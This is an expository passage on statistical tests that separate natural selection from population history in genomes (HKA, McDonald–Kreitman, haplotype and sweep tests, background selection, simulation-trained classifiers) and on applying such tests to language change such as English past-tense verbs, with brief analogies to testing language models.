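SweepFinder and SweeD rarely gave false positives after bottlenecks, but they missed most sweeps. They detected 32% to 34% of single strong sweeps at constant population size, and at most 20% of cases that combined strong, repeated selection with a bottleneck. SweepFinder's initial false positive rate was close to 30% even at constant size, because the program used to set the cutoffs sampled 40 separate individuals, while the program that generated the test data took two sequences from each of 20 individuals. Correcting for this difference brought the rate below 5%. Evidently, a null model that describes the population correctly can still fail if its sampling method doesn't match the one used for the data.

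Poh, Domingues and colleagues (2014), in *On the Prospect of Identifying Adaptive Loci in Recently Bottlenecked Populations*, tried the same kinds of test on a known case of selection. Beach mice in Florida have pale fur that camouflages them on sand, and other experiments had identified a mutation in the gene *Mc1r* that contributes to the colour. Neither kind of test found a significant signal around the mutation. SweepFinder did find strong signals around another colour gene, *Agouti*, in mice from the Sand Hills of Nebraska. Both populations had shrunk by more than 99% about 3,000 years ago, but the Nebraska population was about 20 times larger.

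Poh and colleagues then simulated a sweep in populations with similar histories. They counted a signal within 10,000 letters of the favoured mutation as correct and one elsewhere in the 180,000-letter region as false. The ranges cover different strengths and ages of selection.

| Population model and test | Correct signals | False signals |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, SweepFinder | 0–1% | 3–6% |
| Florida, linkage test | 2–6% | 18–30% |
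| Nebraska, SweepFinder | 0–9% | 5–21% |
| Nebraska, linkage test | 53–64% | 34–44% |

The simulations show that these tests often fail to locate the favoured mutation, even when one exists. Poh and colleagues go further and conclude that most significant results in such populations are probably wrong. The table does not establish this, because every simulation contained a sweep. Some of the false signals may have been real effects of selection that appeared in the wrong place, and the area that counted as wrong was much larger than the area that counted as right.

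Studies of real genomes also disagree about where selection occurred. Xiang-Yu and colleagues cite a comparison of nine searches of the human genome, which together identified 5,110 candidate regions. Only 722 of them, or 14%, appeared in more than one search. False positives caused by population history could explain much of the disagreement, but some may arise because different tests respond to selection of different ages and strengths.

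One test avoids the problem of changing population size by using only the shape of the family tree. A change in size alters how long lines take to meet, but any two lines remain equally likely to meet next. As a result, the oldest split in a tree of *n* sequences is equally likely to put 1, 2 or any other number up to *n* − 1 on a given side. If a new variant appears in *x* sequences, where *x* is more than half of *n*, the larger side must contain at least *x*. The chance of such an uneven split is

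2(*n* − *x*)/(*n* − 1).

In a sample of 100, this chance falls below 5% only if a new variant appears in at least 98 sequences. The sample of 80 and 20 sequences that caused *H* to fail would not mislead this test, because a split at least that uneven has a 40% chance. But if 99 sequences came from one population and one came from another that had long been isolated, the oldest split would probably be 99 to 1. The test would then wrongly indicate selection because of one immigrant.

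## Tests that use comparisons to separate selection from demography

A population's history affects its whole genome, while selection acts on particular parts of it. A bottleneck should remove about as much diversity around one gene as around the others, so selection is a better explanation when one gene has lost far more than the rest. *Detecting selection on nucleotide polymorphisms* (Holsinger, 2023) suggests comparing several genes to separate causes that give the same Tajima's *D*. For a language model, comparing prompts would similarly separate the effect of a low temperature, which narrows the answers to every prompt, from that of a grader that scored answers to only some prompts.

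These tests need an *internal control*, something in the same data that the population's history affected but the suspected selection did not. They differ mainly in what they use as the control.

### Comparing genes: the HKA test

Low diversity around a gene may only mean that the gene rarely mutates, but such a gene also accumulates few differences from its counterpart in a related species. Without selection, diversity within a species and divergence between species are both proportional to the mutation rate, so their ratio should be about the same for every gene. Richard Hudson, Martin Kreitman and Montserrat Aguadé based the *HKA test* on this prediction in 1987.

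The documentation for a program that runs the test, Hey, in *HKA*, lists its parameters. Each gene *i* has its own *θᵢ*, while all genes share *f*, the ratio of the two species' population sizes, and *T*, the time since the species split. With *T* in units of 2*N* generations, the expected counts for each gene are

- variable sites in species 1: *θᵢa*₁
- variable sites in species 2: *fθᵢa*₁′
- differences between one sequence from each species: *θᵢ*[*T* + (1 + *f*)/2].

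Here *a*₁ and *a*₁′ are the sums from Watterson's estimator for the two samples. The term (1 + *f*)/2 accounts for mutations that arose before the split, when the two lines of descent were already separate within the ancestral species.

The HKA test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/variance over all the counts, with variances taken from the neutral model. An ordinary test for a table of counts would use variances that are too small, because sequences from one species share a family tree and so do not vary independently. With *L* genes there are 3*L* counts and *L* + 2 parameters, which leaves 2*L* − 2 degrees of freedom, or *L* − 1 if the second species contributes only one sequence per gene. *Divergence-based tests* (Walsh 2020) gives an example with one degree of freedom and a statistic of 6.09, a value that the neutral model would exceed only 1.4% of the time.

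The reasoning behind the test came from *Adh*, a fruit fly gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. *Excess Polymorphism at the Adh Locus in Drosophila melanogaster* (Kreitman and Aguade, 1986) compared the gene with the DNA on either side of it. The expected counts in the table are calculated as if diversity and divergence were spread evenly over the three regions.

| | Before the gene | Coding region | After the gene |
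|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sites, observed | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Variable sites, expected | 10.8 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Differences from *D. simulans*, observed | 86 | 48 | 31 |
| Differences from *D. simulans*, expected | 55 | 76.9 | 33.1 |

The coding region has more variable sites than expected but far fewer differences from the other species. Relative to its divergence, it is about four times as variable as the region before the gene. A high mutation rate would have raised both counts. Selection that keeps two versions of the enzyme in the population would explain the pattern, because versions that coexist for a long time accumulate differences around them. Holsinger describes a later study in which the excess variation peaked at the single letter that distinguishes the two versions and extended only 200 to 300 letters to each side. Population history alone would not be expected to produce a peak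 at that letter.

Demography can still affect the HKA test, because the test assumes that population sizes have stayed constant since the species split. A bottleneck lowers diversity at every gene, and a larger *T* can account for that average loss. But a bottleneck can also make diversity vary more between genes than it would at constant population size, which causes false positives. With only two genes, the test also can't distinguish too much diversity in one from too little in the other.

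### Comparing sites within a gene: the McDonald–Kreitman test

*Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila* (McDonald and Kreitman, 1991) uses a control from within the same gene. Some mutations change the protein and others are silent. For example, changing the DNA letters CCC to CCG is silent because both code for the amino acid proline, but changing CCC to GCC replaces proline with alanine. Silent and protein-changing sites lie side by side, so they share almost the same family tree and population history. McDonald and Kreitman counted both kinds of mutation in the *Adh* genes of three fruit fly species.

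| | Fixed differences between species | Variable within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-changing | 7 | 2 |
| Silent | 17 | 42 |
| Protein-changing ÷ silent | 0.41 | 0.048 |

Suppose that a fraction *λ* of protein-changing mutations are harmless and that selection quickly removes the rest. Then *λ* lowers both protein-changing counts by the same factor, and the two ratios in the bottom row should be equal. Each cell has a different role in the comparison:

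- The 42 silent variable sites reflect the mutation rate and the size of the gene's family tree within each species, which depends on population history.
- The 17 silent fixed differences reflect the same mutation rate and the time separating the species.
- The 2 protein-changing variable sites, compared with the 42, give an estimate of how many protein changes are harmless.
- The 7 protein-changing fixed differences are the count that favourable selection would raise.

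Without favourable selection, the last count should be about 17 × 2/42 = 0.8. A favoured mutation spreads quickly, so a sample is much more likely to catch it after it has become universal than while it is still variable. The *neutrality index* compares the ratios:

(2/42)/(7/17) = 0.12.

A value of 1 fits the neutral model, and a lower value means more fixed protein changes than the model predicts. One minus the index estimates the share of those changes that selection fixed, here 88%, or about six of the seven. The difference between the ratios is significant (*P* = 0.006), but the estimate depends on only two variable sites, and four would have doubled the index to 0.23.

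An older test uses divergence alone and looks for genes in which protein-changing sites evolve faster than silent ones. An example from *Natural Selection III* shows how much selection this test can miss. In a population of 10,000, let 20% of protein-changing mutations be neutral and 1% have an advantage of 0.1%. The protein-changing rate divided by the silent rate is then

0.2 + 2 × 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.4.

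Selection fixed half of the protein changes, yet the ratio is 0.4, well below 1. The McDonald–Kreitman test would compare this with the ratio of 0.2 among variable sites and correctly estimate that half of the changes were adaptive. Genome-wide use of the test suggests that selection fixed up to about 50% of protein differences between fruit fly species, but only 0–10% of those between humans and other primates.

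Walsh describes the test as robust to demography provided the rate of effectively neutral mutation has not changed over time. Changes in population size can alter that rate. Selection has little effect on a mutation when the absolute value of 4*Ns* is below about 1, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the mutation's advantage or disadvantage. For a disadvantage of 0.01%, 4*Ns* is 0.4 in a population of 1,000 and 40 in a population of 100,000, ignoring the sign. A species that once had a small population may therefore have fixed slightly harmful protein changes by drift, and after the population grew, selection would keep similar changes rare. The excess of fixed changes would look like adaptation.

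Slightly harmful mutations can also hide adaptation. They add to the variation within a population but seldom become fixed, which raises the neutrality index. Some geneticists leave out variants below a frequency of about 5% to reduce this effect, though they disagree about the best cutoff.

### Comparing each place with the rest of the genome

With a whole genome, the rest of the genome can serve as the control for the region under study. A common measure is *F*ₛₜ, the share of the variation at a site that comes from frequency differences between populations. If a variant has a frequency of 90% in one population and 10% in another of equal size, *F*ₛₜ is 0.64, but if the frequencies are 55% and 45%, it is 0.01. Drift and migration affect every site, so a value that is unusually high compared with the rest of the genome may mean that selection favoured different variants in different populations.

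Holsinger describes a scan of human chromosome 7 in four populations from Nigeria, Japan, China and Utah. The scan found many outliers, and a closer look at one part of the chromosome found more, which he takes as a sign of selection at many places. But neighbouring sites often share much of their family tree, so a single chance event can produce a cluster of outliers.

Some outliers appear even when nothing is under selection. A geneticist who flags the top 1% of sites will get a list of candidates from any genome. The data behind the chromosome 7 scan covered about 3.2 million variants across the genome. If all of them were neutral, a cutoff that only one neutral variant in 10,000 exceeds would still flag about 320 by chance.

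A cutoff from a model of the population's history would be better, but Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019) warn in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on* that the effects of history can differ between regions of the genome and imitate selection. In a mild bottleneck like the one Teshima and colleagues modelled, most pairs of lines pass through without meeting. But at some places in the genome nearly all the lines meet by chance, and those places later look as if a sweep had passed through. The rule that demography affects the whole genome therefore holds only on average.

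Kern and Hahn (2018), in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, object that geneticists can fit a history so elaborate that it explains every outlier, including those that selection caused. A cutoff based on such a history might flag no places, while one based on a simple history would probably flag too many.

### Hitchhiking and haplotype tests

Variants near a favoured mutation become more common along with it, which geneticists call *hitchhiking*. A sweep takes roughly 2 log(2*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the mutation's advantage. This is about 2,000 generations in a population of 10,000 when the advantage is 1%. If recombination separates neighbouring letters once in 100 million generations, a variant 50,000 letters away will be separated from the mutation about once during the sweep, on average. Diversity therefore falls across roughly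 50,000 letters on each side of the mutation. The region is wider if selection is stronger or recombination is rarer.

A sweep that is still under way leaves long stretches of matching DNA across *haplotypes*, the combinations of variants on single copies of a chromosome. In a population of 10,000, a neutral variant that has drifted to a frequency of 30% is about 20,000 generations old on average. A variant with a 1% advantage can reach that frequency in about 900 generations. Two sequences whose common ancestor lived 900 generations ago should match for about 56,000 DNA letters on each side of the variant, compared with 2,500 if the ancestor lived 20,000 generations ago.

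The *integrated haplotype score* (iHS) uses this difference. For each letter at a variable site, geneticists calculate the chance that two sequences with that letter match from the site out to increasing distances. The area under the curve measures how far the matching extends. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the old letter's area to the new letter's, so a strongly negative score suggests that the new letter rose quickly in frequency. The old letter acts as a control because local recombination and population history affected its carriers too. Geneticists then standardize the score by subtracting the mean score of variants with the same frequency and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores.

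That last step makes scores comparable across the genome, but it also means that some will always look extreme, even if no variant was under selection. The score also fails after a completed sweep, when no carriers of the old letter remain.

The statistic *H12* does not depend on one chosen site. It starts from haplotype homozygosity, *H1*, which is the sum of the squared haplotype frequencies, but adds the two largest frequencies together before squaring:

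*H12* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)² + *p*₃² + *p*₄² + …

The ratio *H2*/*H1*, where *H2* leaves out the most common haplotype, shows whether one haplotype dominates or several do. The table gives three invented samples.

| Haplotype frequencies | *H1* | *H12* | *H2*/*H1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 10% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| One at 80%, twenty at 1% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.003 |
| Two at 40%, twenty at 1% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

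The last two samples have nearly the same *H12* but very different *H1*. A test based on *H1* would give a much weaker signal when two haplotypes rose together.

### Selection that leaves a weak trace

In a *soft sweep*, selection favours several copies of a variant at once, so two haplotypes can rise together. The variant may already have been present when selection began, as in the maize simulations where Tajima's *D* performed badly, or the same mutation may have occurred more than once. In a *hard sweep*, all the favoured copies descend from one original.

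*H12* is more sensitive to soft sweeps than *H1*, but a high value does not prove that one occurred, because a bottleneck can also make a few haplotypes common. Studies of fruit flies and humans have reported widespread soft sweeps, but Jensen and colleagues argue that these studies did not properly account for unknown population histories. Incomplete soft sweeps are even harder to detect. Pritchard suggests that much recent human selection may have taken this form, which most analyses would not clearly show.

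Adaptation can also spread over many genes. Thousands of variants influence height, for example, so selection can make people taller by changing the frequency of each one slightly. Suppose selection raises the frequencies of 1,000 height-increasing variants by one percentage point each, while drift typically moves each one by five points in either direction. The change in any single variant is too small to distinguish from drift. But if the variants drift independently, drift typically moves their average by only about 0.16 points, so a one-point rise in the average is more than six standard deviations.

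Kern and Hahn describe tests that pool variants in this way. The geneticist must first know which version of each variant increases the trait, usually from a study that compares many people's genomes and traits. If the researchers mistook a difference in ancestry for an effect on height, the error can bias the estimated effects of all the variants in the same direction, and averaging will not remove it. Without a list of relevant variants, geneticists have little to test, and Pritchard concludes that this kind of adaptation remains difficult to detect.

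### Background selection

Diversity can also fall around a gene because selection removes harmful mutations there, a process called *background selection*. When a harmful mutation dies out, the neutral variants on the same copy of the chromosome die out with it. In the long run, the surviving copies descend mostly from those without harmful mutations, so diversity falls as if the population had been smaller at that part of the genome.

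Let *L* be the number of DNA letters at which a mutation would be harmful, *μ* the mutation rate per letter, and *hs* the disadvantage to a person with one harmful copy. At any time, about *Lμ*/*hs* of the chromosomes carry a harmful mutation in the region. If recombination separates the region from a neutral site with probability *r* per generation, the site's expected diversity is

*π*₀[1 − *Lμ*/(*hs*(1 + *r*/*hs*)²)],

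where *π*₀ is the diversity without background selection. With 100,000 such letters, a mutation rate of one in 100 million and a disadvantage of 1%, a site right beside the region loses 10% of its diversity. A site about a million letters away, where *r* is 1%, loses 2.5%. The effects multiply, so ten such regions close together would leave only 35%. The formula assumes that selection is much stronger than drift.

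In 1992, David Begun and Charles Aquadro reported that fruit flies have less diversity where recombination is rare, and attributed this to hitchhiking with favoured mutations. The next year, Brian Charlesworth and colleagues proposed background selection as an alternative. Both would produce this pattern, but frequent hard sweeps should leave an extra dip in diversity around protein changes that recently spread through the whole species.

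Pritchard reports that humans show no such extra dip. A model with background selection alone accounts for most of the variation in diversity between million-letter regions and predicts the diversity around fixed protein changes. The comparison could have detected hard sweeps even if a 1% advantage had fixed only 10% of those changes, but it had less power to detect soft sweeps. Fruit flies, unlike humans, show a clear extra dip.

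A place with low diversity may therefore have been under selection even though no variant there was favoured. Demography also complicates the calculation. Barroso and Ragsdale (2025) point out in *A model for background selection in non-equilibrium populations* that earlier models assumed a constant population size and were inaccurate for weakly harmful mutations, around which diversity falls most sharply. They developed formulas that allow population size to change.

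### How much of the genome does selection shape?

Kern and Hahn argue that genome data have overwhelmingly refuted the neutral theory. They cite the large share of protein changes that are adaptive in fruit flies and other species, and the link between diversity and recombination, which they call nearly universal. From that link they infer that selection affects almost every place in every genome. If so, diversity in most places would not be at the balance between mutation and drift that the theory requires.

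Jensen and colleagues reply that Kern and Hahn define the theory too narrowly. It always allowed for selection against harmful mutations, and background selection extends that idea. Protein-coding DNA makes up less than 2% of the human genome, so adaptation in proteins reveals little about the rest. Selection at nearby sites also doesn't change a neutral mutation's chance of spreading to the whole species, so most differences between species can still be neutral. Jensen and colleagues add that geneticists have measured the link with recombination in relatively few species, and that recombination may itself cause mutations. Kern and Hahn had anticipated the last objection. If recombination caused mutations, divergence between species should also be higher where recombination is common, but Begun and Aquadro found no such relationship.

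Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "neutral theory". A neutral site can lose diversity because of selection on nearby sites, and each side can count that site in its favour. The factual disagreement is mainly about how common sweeps are, and the answer probably differs between species. *Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species* compared a purely neutral model with models of background selection and hitchhiking. The neutral model did better in large-bodied species with small ranges, which tend to have small populations. Kern and Hahn's claim about every organism therefore seems too strong. Both sides agree that a model of neutral variation in a population of constant size describes most genomes poorly, which is a problem for any test that uses it as the null model.

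### Building a baseline before testing for selection

*Recommendations for improving statistical inference in population genomics* (Johri, Aquadro and colleagues, 2022) shows that a wrong model can easily fit the data. The researchers simulated DNA with 33 genes in three populations. The first had a constant size and background selection but no favoured mutations, the second also had repeated sweeps, and the third had a bottleneck as well. They fitted two wrong models to samples of 100 sequences. One model assumed that every site was neutral and that the population had changed size once. The other assumed repeated sweeps, a constant size and no harmful mutations. Both models fitted all three populations well, so the sweep model fitted even the population that had no sweeps.

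A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a model unless the alternatives fit badly. Johri and colleagues also describe a circular problem, in which geneticists need to know a population's history to estimate selection and vice versa. For example, background selection can look like population growth, and wrongly including growth in the history then distorts the search for sweeps.

Johri and colleagues advise starting with a *baseline model* of the processes that are certain to be occurring, including mutation, recombination, drift under a plausible history, and selection against harmful mutations and its effects on nearby sites. Where a value is uncertain, they recommend trying the whole plausible range. The baseline should also reproduce the flaws in the data. When they removed a third of the variants that appeared only once, as poor sequencing might, the wrong models gave considerably different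 results.

Some departures from the baseline closely resemble selection. In one simulation of a neutral population of constant size, the offspring of a single individual replaced 5% or 10% of the population every generation, and the sweep model wrongly inferred frequent, strong selection. Assuming uniform mutation and recombination rates when they actually varied could also make sweeps appear stronger than they were.

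The next step is to add sweeps to the baseline and measure how often a test detects them, and how often it gives a positive result without them. This may show that the test can detect only sweeps that finished recently and had an advantage above 1%. Johri and colleagues conclude that if the results of simulations with and without sweeps overlap too much, the data can't be used to tell whether a sweep occurred. Johri, Pfeifer and Jensen (2023) built such a baseline for the Yoruba of West Africa in *Developing an evolutionary baseline model for humans*. They estimated selection against harmful mutations and population history together, and inferred that the population had recently grown sixfold.

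### Classifiers trained on simulations

A *simulation-trained classifier* combines many statistics instead of relying on one. Researchers simulate thousands of DNA regions with no sweep, a hard sweep or a soft sweep, and calculate the same statistics for each region. The classifier learns which combinations of values go with each of the three cases, and the researchers then apply it to real DNA. Daniel Schrider and Andrew Kern used this approach to argue that soft sweeps are the main form of adaptation in humans.

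The program learns what regions without a sweep look like from simulations that assume a particular population history. Suppose a classifier uses one statistic that averages 0 in neutral regions and −3 after a sweep, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A cutoff of −1.5 labels 93% of each kind correctly. If the real population went through a bottleneck that moved the neutral average to −1 and raised the standard deviation to 1.5, the same cutoff would label 37% of neutral regions as sweeps. Testing on new simulations with the same wrong history would not reveal the problem, because the classifier would still be 93% accurate on them.

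The choice of statistics can reduce errors from assuming the wrong population history. Schrider and Kern divide each statistic by its total over a row of neighbouring windows, so a loss of diversity that affects all the windows equally cancels out. This doesn't remove the extra variation between windows that a bottleneck can cause. Kern and Hahn describe the newer classifiers as suitably robust to a wrong history, but they give no error rates to support this, and Kern helped develop the method.

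*On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* rejects Schrider and Kern's use of the approach and denies that their program is a supervised learning algorithm. The approach relies on simulations because nobody has a large set of real genomes in which the true causes are known, so the labels can only be as good as the simulations' assumptions. Even without machine learning, one wrong assumption can cause many errors. SweepFinder, for example, produced many false positives when the sampling did not match what it assumed. Researchers can look for similar failures in a classifier by training it on one plausible history and testing it on several others.

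## What happened when these tests were applied to words and customs

People copy names, words and pottery designs from one another, so customs have variants, inheritance and drift much as genes do. Linguists and archaeologists have borrowed geneticists' methods to test whether variants became common because people preferred them or only through chance in copying. Much of their data is text, which makes this work the closest precedent for testing a language model.

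### Random copying

In a neutral model of culture, people copy at random. New parents, for example, give their baby the name of a randomly chosen earlier baby, or occasionally invent one. No name has an advantage, yet a few become very common by luck while most stay rare. In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) describe early studies that compared this prediction with baby names, US patents and pottery motifs, and found support for random copying in each.

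Those studies relied on simulations, which O'Dwyer and Kandler replaced with a formula. Their model assumes that each use of a name leads to another use at rate *b* and drops out of circulation at a slightly higher rate *d*, while newly invented names make up the difference. A new name starts with one use, and the probability that this use drops out before anyone copies it is *d*/(*b* + *d*), so just over half of all names should appear only once. Among names used more often, the share with *k* uses is roughly proportional to *k*^(−3/2), so names with 400 uses are an eighth as common as names with 100. Beyond about [*b*/(*d* − *b*)]² uses, the share falls much faster.

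This curve depends only on the ratio of *d* to *b*, which can be estimated from the total number of babies and the number of different names. If 100,000 babies have 1,000 different names, the best estimate of *b*/(*d* − *b*) is 99,000/1,000 = 99, and the faster fall should begin at around 9,800 babies per name. The rest of the curve can then be used to test the model.

A complete record of Australian baby names failed that test. Only the popular names followed the curve, while a simulation in which parents tended to avoid new names matched the whole record. Studies of culture have often used only the most popular variants, and doing so here would have wrongly supported random copying.

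Even with complete data, a good fit is weak evidence. O'Dwyer and Kandler cite an earlier finding that some copying biases produce the same distribution as unbiased copying. Similarly, their own match doesn't prove that Australian parents avoided new names, since another preference might match equally well. Data from several dates can help. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) reports that baby names and Hittite pottery bowls both fitted random copying at a single point in time, but closer study found departures in both, for instance in how quickly new types replaced the most common ones.

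In a 2016 paper, Sindi and Dale compared changes in the use of a set of English words in Google's scanned books from 1901 to 2008 with a neutral model, and found "pervasive and systematic departures from neutrality". But a word can depart from neutrality without anyone preferring it. "Television", for example, became common because there were televisions to write about. The mix of books can also affect the result, and critics say Google's collection contains too much scientific writing from the 20th century onwards.

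Comparing two forms with the same meaning avoids much of this problem. If people write more about sneaking, "sneaked" and "snuck" should both become more common, but the share of "snuck" should stay the same.

### The frequency increment test

Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, designed a test for this kind of share. Let *ν*ᵢ be a variant's frequency at time *t*ᵢ. The *frequency increment test* divides each change by a measure of how far drift would typically move the variant:

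*Y*ᵢ = (*ν*ᵢ − *ν*ᵢ₋₁)/√[2*ν*ᵢ₋₁(1 − *ν*ᵢ₋₁)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁)].

Drift moves a variant furthest when its frequency is near 50% and when more time has passed, and the division removes both effects. Under drift alone, the *Y* values should then scatter around zero with variance 1/*N*, where *N* is the population size. Nobody knows *N* for a language, so the test estimates the scatter from the *Y* values themselves. With *L* changes, it calculates

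*t* = (average of *Y*)/(standard deviation of *Y*/√*L*)

and compares the result with Student's *t*-distribution with *L* − 1 degrees of freedom. That gives *P*, the chance that drift alone would produce an average at least this far from zero.

The table shows the test applied to two invented series, each with consecutive values one time unit apart. Both series contain the same five frequencies, start at 20% and end at 65%.

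| Frequencies | *Y* values | Average | *t* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.18, 0.23, 0.07, 0.21 | 0.17 | 4.8 | 0.017 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.53, −0.28, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 0.35 |

The second series has the larger average but gives no evidence of selection, because a variant that fluctuates this much could easily have ended at 65% by chance. The test result therefore depends on both the size and the steadiness of a change.

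The test needs at least three measurements over time, which for a language model would mean several training checkpoints. It also assumes the *Y* values follow a normal distribution, which fails when a variant is close to 0% or 100%. It can miss selection that is either too weak or too strong. If a variant takes over between the first two measurements, the later ones contain no information. For a variant that starts at 50%, Feder and colleagues estimate that a series of 100 generations is best at detecting an advantage of about 3%, while one of 1,000 generations is best at detecting 0.3%.

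The test gave mixed results on laboratory populations. Feder and colleagues chose three yeast mutations that were probably all beneficial, and the test detected two of them. It worked best when applied to only part of each time series, which someone had to choose. In a virus that had evolved at high temperatures, most of the mutations were probably beneficial, but only one gave a significant result. The virus's mutation frequencies came from samples of ten or fewer.

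### English verbs, "do" and negation

In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (2017), Newberry, Ahern and colleagues applied the test to three changes in English grammar. For past tenses, they used the Corpus of Historical American English, which has more than 400 million words from 1810 to 2009, and found 36 verbs with two past-tense forms that each occurred at least 50 times. They used the Penn Parsed Corpora of Historical English, about seven million words of British texts, for "do", and the Penn–Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Middle English for negation.

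| Change | Uses counted | Assigned to selection | Drift not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense of 36 verbs | 704,081 | Towards "lit", "woke", "snuck", "dove", "weaved" and "smelled" | The other 30 verbs |
| "You say not" to "You do not say" | 20,729 | Negative statements (*P* = 0.005) and negative commands (0.003) | Positive questions (0.18) and negative questions (0.27) |
| "Ic ne secge" to "I ne seye not" to "I say not" | 5,475 | Both steps (0.02 and 0.04) | None |

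Four of the six verbs that showed signs of selection were becoming irregular, although linguists had expected verbs to become more regular. The evidence for any one of the six is modest. If all 36 verbs tested had only drifted, about 1.8 would have had a *P* below 0.05 by chance, so Newberry and colleagues estimate that 30% of the six are false discoveries. None of the verbs would pass a strict correction for 36 tests, which requires a *P* below 0.0014. The lowest was 0.003, for "lit". The evidence for selection is stronger for the group as a whole, because the 36 *P* values were less evenly distributed than they would be under drift alone (*P* = 0.002).

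Failing to reject drift does not show that drift was the cause, as Newberry and colleagues acknowledge. For "knit", they estimate that selection was probably present but too weak to detect. They are less cautious about "do", suggesting that it first became common in questions by chance and that people then preferred it in statements and commands for consistency. But a *P* of 0.18 or 0.27 is also compatible with selection that the test missed. The values also depend on the details of the data. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version with 16,072 uses, reported 0.77 for negative questions, although the verdicts were the same.

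The test also can't show what people preferred. Newberry and colleagues propose rhyme as one cause. "Dove" became more common as cars increased the use of "drove", and "quit" replaced "quitted" as "hit" and "split" became more frequent. The explanation is plausible, but they looked for rhymes after seeing which verbs had changed.

They also found that rare verbs drift more than common ones. Among the 20 verbs most consistent with drift, the estimated population size rose with the verb's frequency (a correlation of 0.66). But sampling error would produce the same pattern. "Knit" has about 96 uses per time period in their data and "know" about 13,000, so the measured share for "knit" would fluctuate more even if speakers' habits never changed.

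### Grouping the years differently

Few verbs occur often enough to give a reliable frequency every year, so researchers group years into *bins*. Newberry and colleagues set the number of bins for each verb to the natural logarithm of its total uses, rounded up, and put roughly the same number of uses in each bin. "Light" has 8,869 uses and therefore ten bins. The first covers 1810–1863 and the last covers 1994–2009.

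Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the years into bins. The overall result held, with most groupings assigning between three and seven verbs to selection, but which verbs these were depended on the grouping. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" were significant in most groupings. "Sneak" was significant in nearly all the groupings by equal numbers of uses, but in none of those by equal numbers of years. Between 9 and 11 verbs never had a *P* below 0.2 when the bins held equal numbers of uses. In 37% of analyses, the *Y* values departed too far from a normal distribution for the test to be valid.

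The choice of time bins can hide a change, as "burn" shows. In Newberry and colleagues' first bin, 86% of past tenses were already "burned", which leaves little change to detect. When the data are grouped by decade, the share rises from 36% to 62% to 82%, fast enough to suggest selection. Using fewer bins also weakens the test itself. In the steady series from the worked example, keeping only the first, third and fifth frequencies raises *P* from 0.017 to 0.14.

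Karjus and colleagues then simulated a population of 1,000 over 200 generations. Without selection, the test gave false positives about 5% of the time on the full series and more often when generations were grouped into bins. Averaging can explain the increase because it cancels out some of the drift within each bin. The differences between neighbouring averages then have only about two-thirds of the variance that drift produces over the same interval, so the test underestimates drift. Averaging hardly affects the total change across a long series, so *t* comes out about 1.22 times too large, which would raise a 5% false positive rate to about 11%.

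Grouping years into bins can also hide strong selection. When a variant started at 5% and had a 4% advantage, the test worked well however the years were grouped. With a 10% advantage and ten bins, it missed more than 90% of cases, because the variant rises from 5% to 95% in about 60 generations, or three bins, and the remaining bins show almost no change.

Some of the problems come from language itself. "Telled" occurs only four times after the third of the twelve bins for "tell", always in fiction and apparently to portray a certain kind of character. Newberry and colleagues added one to the counts in empty bins to avoid frequencies of zero. The measured share of "telled" then changed with the total number of uses of "tell", and the verb's *P* of 0.12 reflects little besides those changes. Many late uses of "spilt" are adjectives, as in "spilt milk", and do not compete with "spilled".

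Newberry commented on the criticism before it was published. The closest thing to a reply is a chapter by Clark (2020), a co-author of the original study, in *Drift, finite populations, and language change*, which defends drift as the null model. Clark produced an S-shaped rise, which linguists often read as a sign of selection, by random copying among 50 individuals and averaging the results over five periods. This is a good reason to test for drift before explaining a change. It doesn't answer the objection that the test's result for a particular verb depends on how the data are binned, and Clark's example shows how grouping can make drift look like selection.

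### Do newer methods agree?

In *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the dependence on how the data are grouped into bins. They trained a neural network to label simulated series as drift or selection, varying the number of bins and adding noise during training so that it would learn to handle both. On new simulations without selection, the network's false positive rate averaged 8.1% across groupings, compared with 10.1% for the frequency increment test. The network also kept detecting strong selection when there were few bins. Neither method reliably detected a 0.1% selective advantage. On ungrouped series, the network found it in 10% of cases and the test in 6%.

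The network gave 24 of the 36 real verbs the same label in all seven groupings by fixed numbers of years, while the test did so for only five. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which sorted the test's results into three classes and the network's into two. Nobody knows the right answer for any of these verbs, so even the consistent labels may still be wrong.

The simulations also all used a population of 1,000, whereas Newberry and colleagues' estimates for real verbs range from under 100 to over 20,000. At a frequency of 50%, drift typically moves a variant by 1.6 percentage points per generation in a population of 1,000 and by 5 points in a population of 100. A network trained only on the smaller movements could misclassify the larger ones as selection. Karsdorp and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to make simulations resemble real data, but argue that their approach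 at least makes the assumptions explicit.

Guerrero Montero and colleagues, who include three of the four critics, reanalysed the verbs using a method that calculates how likely each series is with and without selection. The method does not assume that changes are normally distributed, an assumption that failed in 28% of their runs of the older test. The results still varied with the grouping, which they attribute to the data rather than the method. Of the ten verbs they identified as the most likely cases of selection, only "light", "wake" and "smell" were among Newberry and colleagues' six. The table compares the results for four verbs.

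| Verb | Newberry and colleagues | Karsdorp and colleagues | Guerrero Montero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | Drift not rejected (*P* = 0.24) | Selection | Selection |
| Lean | Drift not rejected (*P* = 0.85) | Selection | Selection |
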